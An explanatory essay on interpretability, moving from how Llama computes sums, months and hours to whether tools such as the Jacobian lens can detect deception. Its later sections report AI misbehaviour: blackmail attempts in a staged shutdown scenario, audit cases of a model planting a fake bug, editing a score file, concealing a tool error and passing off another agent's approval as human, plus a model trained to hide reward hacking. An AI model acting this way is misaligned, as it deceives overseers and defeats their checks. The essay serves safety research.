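A model may get a calculation right in one format and wrong in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Llama-3-8B got 75.4 per cent of a set of multiplications right in symbols, 96.9 per cent in Python code and 65.3 per cent in word problems. The study examines whether the model uses different neurons for each format or the same neurons with different values.

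The researchers ranked the most important neurons in the later layers separately for each format, at the last token before the answer. The three lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. With only the shared neurons kept in the later layers, the model added and subtracted almost as well as normal. Removing the shared neurons hurt performance far more than removing random ones.

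Next, they found calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors. For multiplication, copying corrected 80 to 85 per cent. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

The study concludes that most failures come from different activation states in a shared circuit, which goes a little beyond the evidence. In the successful run, the late neurons already represented the right answer or something close to it, so copying their values may just have copied the answer. The experiment shows that the last part of the network can turn these values into an answer whatever the format, but not why the neurons had the wrong values in the failed run. The cause could lie in the attention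 heads that find the numbers in a story or in the earlier layers, both of which the study left unchanged.

The shared neurons don't always have the same labels either. When the researchers sorted them into types of rule, as Nikankin and colleagues had done, only 53.9 per cent of the addition neurons got exactly the same types in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 30.6 per cent. Most of the others kept some of their types, so the overlap was well above chance. But a neuron's label for sums in symbols evidently only partly predicts when it fires in a word problem.

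### Months, weekdays and hours

Llama's use of ordinary addition for months is the best evidence that a mechanism can serve more than one task. Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle of months that Llama3.1-8B might have used instead, and found it at the token for the month in the question. But at the last token, a circle for the answer became readable only in layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the two inputs.

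The researchers also moved a result from a plain sum into a question about months. When the result came from "6 + 8 =", the model tended to answer February, whatever the original question was. For months, the transfer worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. It also worked at least 40 per cent of the time for weekdays and hours.

The same neurons are active in plain sums and in calendar and clock sums. Under the same criterion, 28 neurons mattered for plain sums, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays or hours were among the 28. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to seven months after June and seven hours after 06:00. It also responds to seventeen hours after 16:00, where both numbers are ten larger.

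This also explains some of Llama's mistakes. The model answers wrongly when asked which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues moved its intermediate result from such failed questions into a plain sum, they found the right total, in this case 30, in 63 per cent of attempts. Llama had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. They did not study how it makes that conversion, and they did not test subtraction, as in "four months before July", or any other model.

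Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same work, suggests that training favours this reuse because a network has a limited number of weights. That is plausible, but it doesn't let us predict which tasks will share a mechanism. Llama can't reliably calculate the remainder of a sum after division by 12 when asked to do so explicitly, although finding the month requires the same calculation.

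### Which parts carry over

The explanation of how models represent numbers has the widest support. Circles and waves in base 10 appear in models with different tokens, in plain sums and questions about months, and in a small network that only multiplies. The late neurons that turn intermediate values into an answer also play the same role across formats, at least within the Llama-3 models. In both cases, the evidence comes mainly from the stages after the model has found the right numbers in the text.

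The procedure generalizes less well. The carry heads of Mistral, Llama2 and Gemma do the same job for short carries but not for long ones. The networks that carry exactly learned to do so from training data with many more of the difficult cases. Little research has yet examined how the model finds the right numbers in a sentence.

How similar two questions look is therefore a poor guide to whether one explanation covers both. Researchers can use what they know about how Llama adds 36 and 59 to explain a fair amount about how it finds the month six months after August. They can explain much less about how it adds 147,382 and 255,634, although that is also a plain sum, because Llama has to write the first three digits of the answer before it reaches the column that decides the third digit.

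## What the difficulty implies for explaining complex behaviour

Safety researchers want to look inside a language model to see whether it is deceiving someone, mainly because a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence about its deception. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this reason in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. But deception involves facts, another person's beliefs and some kind of aim. If nobody can fully explain how a model adds 36 and 59, it seems unlikely that anyone can explain how it deceives.

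### From sums to deception

For addition, researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which is how Ameisen and colleagues discovered that some of their feature labels were wrong. Researchers also knew the right answer to every sum, and could write down exact methods of adding and look for them in the model.

Nobody can list all the conversations in which a model might deceive someone, and deception has no exact definition to test against. The same false sentence may be a lie, a mistake, or a line for a character the user asked the model to play. Telling these apart requires knowledge of the model's internal state, which the explanation was supposed to provide.

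The inference from simple computations to complex behaviour is strong if an explanation has to cover everything from the location of the computation down to the weights. No one has such an account of how a general-purpose model does addition, and there is no reason to expect one for deception any sooner.

The difficulty of explaining simple computations is much weaker evidence against partial explanations of complex behaviour than against complete ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that GPT-J represents numbers on circles without knowing how it combines two of them. Similarly, researchers might find that a model represents a statement as false while asserting it, without knowing how it came to assert it. Sums may even be unusually hard to interpret, because the steps between 36 + 59 and 95 involve angles and rough sizes, which people rarely put into words. The steps before a deceptive answer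 might include "the user doesn't know this" or "this is a test", and a model trained on text could well represent such things in a form close to words.

### What we want the explanation for

An incomplete explanation can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another:

| Purpose | Example | What the unexplained part can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the model represents something | Does it represent these search results as fake? | Cause missed cases and false alarms |
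| Explain one output | Why did it answer 1995? | Hide further causes |
| Guarantee that a behaviour is absent | Will it never blackmail anyone? | Contain the behaviour |

A detector can be useful despite its errors, as long as researchers can measure them. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve deception, and a detector finds 90 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the others. People would then have to read about 10,100 conversations instead of a million, but more than 99 per cent of these would be harmless, and the detector would still miss ten deceptive ones.

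To explain one output, we need the causes that made a difference in that case. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with the journal citation explains quite well why Haiku's answer of 1995 ended in 5, even though it doesn't explain how the model got the journal's founding year.

A guarantee has to cover every input and every part of the network. We can ignore the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues could not match to any rule if we only want to know what usually supports the answer 158, but we have to account for them to prove that the model never answers 168 instead. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with their proofs, because they had to assume the worst about everything they had not explained.

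### The case against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argue in their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic explanation is the wrong goal. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule in the atmosphere. Both are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak connections produce patterns that no single part contains.

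They also point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If such a short text could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, we probably wouldn't have needed such a large model.

The argument from size has less force against an explanation of a single behaviour than against one of the whole model, because an explanation of a single behaviour can leave out nearly everything else. For example, a small fraction of the neurons in Llama3-8B's later layers was enough to preserve most of its arithmetic.

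Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is stronger. Any short explanation leaves out exceptions, and a model's risks often arise in those exceptions. For example, the one-column rule for carrying in addition describes most sums well, but someone who worked it out from ordinary sums might never notice the rare ones where the rule doesn't determine the carry and the model's answer is a guess. A model that deceives people only in unusual circumstances would pose the same problem, with worse consequences.

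In the essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, and call the returns on the whole effort "roughly nonexistent". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and DeepMind gave research on them lower priority in March 2025.

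Hendrycks and Hiscott's judgement was too harsh even when they made it, given what Nanda and colleagues had already worked out about modular addition. It is harder to defend now that Feucht and colleagues have traced part of Llama's addition to 28 neurons. But neither result has made a deployed model safer, which is the benefit Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correlate with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this has made models more honest and harder to attack. The approach doesn't require knowing how the model computes anything, but it also provides no guarantee, because a pattern that correlates with honesty in the tested examples may not do so elsewhere.

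### Settling for partial explanations

Nanda, who started from the mechanistic side, has moved in a similar direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team at Google DeepMind described giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and give a clear result. They recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail.

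In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet notices that it is being tested. In that work, steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods.

Neel Nanda no longer expects interpretability to rule anything out. Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that he considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. The forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic way to reach the "robust guarantees" some people want. He thinks researchers can still produce a good deal that is useful for safety once they accept this.

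*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the approach "quietly broken" and objects to judging tools by a chosen downstream measure. There is good reason to worry about such measures when studying deception. A proxy task needs examples in which researchers know whether the model is deceiving someone, and the easiest way to get them is to train a model to deceive. A tool could score well by detecting traces of that training, then fail on a model that had learned to deceive in some other way.

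In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team still accepts projects that start from curiosity and have no immediate use, provided that researchers limit the time they spend and eventually check their results on a proxy task. This reduces the risk of studying something irrelevant, but the check is only as good as the proxy.

### Reading words from the middle of a model

The best evidence that high-level content can be easier to read than arithmetic comes from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, refines early decoding. Instead of skipping the remaining layers, it replaces them with their average effect:

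J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

word scores = W · norm( J(ℓ) · h(ℓ, t) )

Here h(ℓ, t) is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, and W is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. The derivative measures how a tiny change at layer ℓ affects the final stream at the same token and at later ones. Averaging it over 1,000 prompts removes effects that depend on a particular context. The result is a ranked list of words for each layer and token.

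For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unstated intermediate step produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of attempts with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

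A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so a further experiment tested whether the lens does better. For each unspoken step, it used a separate probe and split the probe's direction into a part that a few lens directions can express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When the lens values for that step were held fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in only 6 per cent.

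In his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda reports repeating the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and finding the same effects, though some were weaker. On some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step, so the "ant" direction might in principle work because it already contains some "6". In Sonnet, swapping the step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against that explanation.

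The lens also works on arithmetic with several steps. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49, and the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens's list in that order. Activation patching confirmed that the model uses each number at about the depth where the lens finds it. These results give the order of the steps but don't explain how the model carries them out, which fits Nanda's general point that the lens finds a model's variables and not its algorithms. How the model gets 21 from 4 and 17 is the same open question as how it gets 95 from 36 and 59.

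Numbers were also the hardest content to change. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in questions about them. For example, replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Of 192 swaps, 76 gave the predicted answer. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in another part of its activations, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the number words, such as positions on circles. Either way, difficulty with numbers is a poor guide to how hard it is to read other concepts, such as "France" or "fake".

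### What the lens added to safety tests

Anthropic tested the lens on a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before Sonnet had written anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

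Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to tests and fiction. The model wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, although it still refused in 93 per cent of runs.

Nanda cautions that removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and what it writes influences what it does next. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of silent recognition from the effect of the written reasoning.

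Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to four cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

| What the model did | Words the lens listed |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug, so decided to insert one and present it as a discovery | "panic", "fake" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system it was scoring | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output without saying so | "hiding", "secret" |
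| Had another agent approve its action and treated this as human approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In the first case, "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception, so a monitor could have raised an alarm early. In all four cases, though, the model's actions already showed that something was wrong. The lens mainly added hints about intent, which are easy to over-interpret. For example, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong output. Gurnee and colleagues trace the word to the instructions, which had described the tool calls as private.

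Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents such words as things that Claude is thinking but not saying. A list of words can't establish that much, because it doesn't show how the words relate. "Fake" referred to the situation in the blackmail test and to an invented bug in the audit. In another test, discussed in Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5, "fake" and "injection" referred to search results that the tester had made up. Someone has to read the transcript to tell these uses apart.

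Even so, the lens can draw attention to explanations that people would miss. In the search example, Opus 4.5 ignored the made-up results and invented its own. Nanda says it wouldn't have occurred to him that the model might have taken the made-up results for an attempt to manipulate it.

Four chosen cases can't show how often the same words appear in harmless transcripts, or how often a model misbehaves without them. Nanda expects many false alarms and wants more data. An experiment in which an AI agent used the lens to audit other transcripts gives some evidence of misses. By his account, the agent did much worse on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, and on unexpected changes of language. He isn't sure whether the lens, the agent or the labels were at fault. He sees the lens as a good source of hypotheses but a less reliable way to test them.

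### Why finding nothing is not enough

A model can use information that the lens doesn't show. To continue a text with lines of roughly equal length, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the lens while Sonnet did this. They also changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties, which did not move the line breaks.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long a line was, the lens showed numbers at twenty places in the text, and the same change turned the answer from 46 into 65. The model had the count in both cases, but the lens showed it only when the question was asked. They warn that the lens might also miss a harmful behaviour that training had reinforced until it became automatic, and they do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

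The lens could also miss things in other ways. It can name only concepts that have a single-token name, and it reveals little of interest in the first third of the layers. The content it reads never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. That didn't matter for the question about spiders, because swapping one direction changed the answer. But to guarantee that nothing had gone unnoticed, we would have to know what the rest of the activations can do.

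Tests of behaviour have a similar limit. Even if the 180 runs without blackmail had been independent, they would have been compatible with a true blackmail rate of up to about 1.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They were less informative than that because they used only six versions of one scenario, and removing 28 directions was enough to bring out blackmail.

Combining imperfect methods helps most when they miss different cases. Two detectors that each miss 10 per cent of deceptive conversations will together miss only 1 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but related detectors tend to miss the same conversations. Nanda notes that the Jacobian lens and another recent method, which describes activations in sentences, both rely on how a model represents words. He takes their agreement as some confirmation, but both might miss a deceptive plan that doesn't involve easily named concepts.

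A harmless explanation that fits the model's behaviour also wouldn't guarantee safety unless the harmful explanations had been ruled out. Even six neurons can have thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests.

### More explanation, with AI doing the work

Amodei reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Hendrycks and Hiscott. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how very powerful systems work, and believes they can find out in time. In 2025, he bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models, like an MRI scan in medicine. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027.

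Amodei wants a check-up that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, and he says that every advance helps. He therefore disagrees with Nanda less than it seems. Both would use incomplete explanations to look for deception, but Amodei expects those explanations to become far more complete.

The main obstacle is the amount of work. Anthropic has found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He also expects millions of circuits. Lindsey and colleagues need roughly an hour to trace one prompt. If each circuit took one person an hour, a million circuits would keep 500 people busy for a year. Anthropic already uses an AI system to label features, and Amodei hopes to automate the search for circuits as well. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, some of the labelling will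 be easier, but a person or an AI system would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

AI agents can do more of the work of explaining models than people can, but they also need a way to check their results. An agent could test its explanation of addition on thousands of sums, but it would have no similar set of known answers for deception, and it might produce millions of plausible explanations that nobody can verify. An agent that is itself deceptive could also leave out some of what it finds.

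Researchers can check a method against a known answer by deliberately training a problem into a model. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a version of the model without the hidden aim. Neither word appeared with early decoding.

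Nanda was very impressed by this, because the hidden aim had taken many researchers some time to find. But he cautions that such narrow training tends to make a model represent its new subject all the time. A hidden aim acquired during ordinary training might leave a much fainter trace. So success at detecting planted problems is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how many natural problems the same tool would miss.

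### When models write less of their reasoning

For now, developers can learn a lot by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Haiku's mistaken account of its own addition shows that a model's text can misdescribe its calculation. But when a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer, that reasoning is part of how it gets there, not just a later account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions at each token, Sonnet did much worse on school maths problems when it had to answer directly than when it wrote out its working. They think the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

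Nanda doesn't expect models to keep writing down the steps that matter most for safety, because larger models can do more steps in a single pass and may not need to. He therefore wants methods like the lens as a backup. These methods would be even more valuable for models that reason in vectors instead of text, but such models might also be harder to read. With enough training, their internal representations could drift away from the directions that correspond to words, which the lens depends on.
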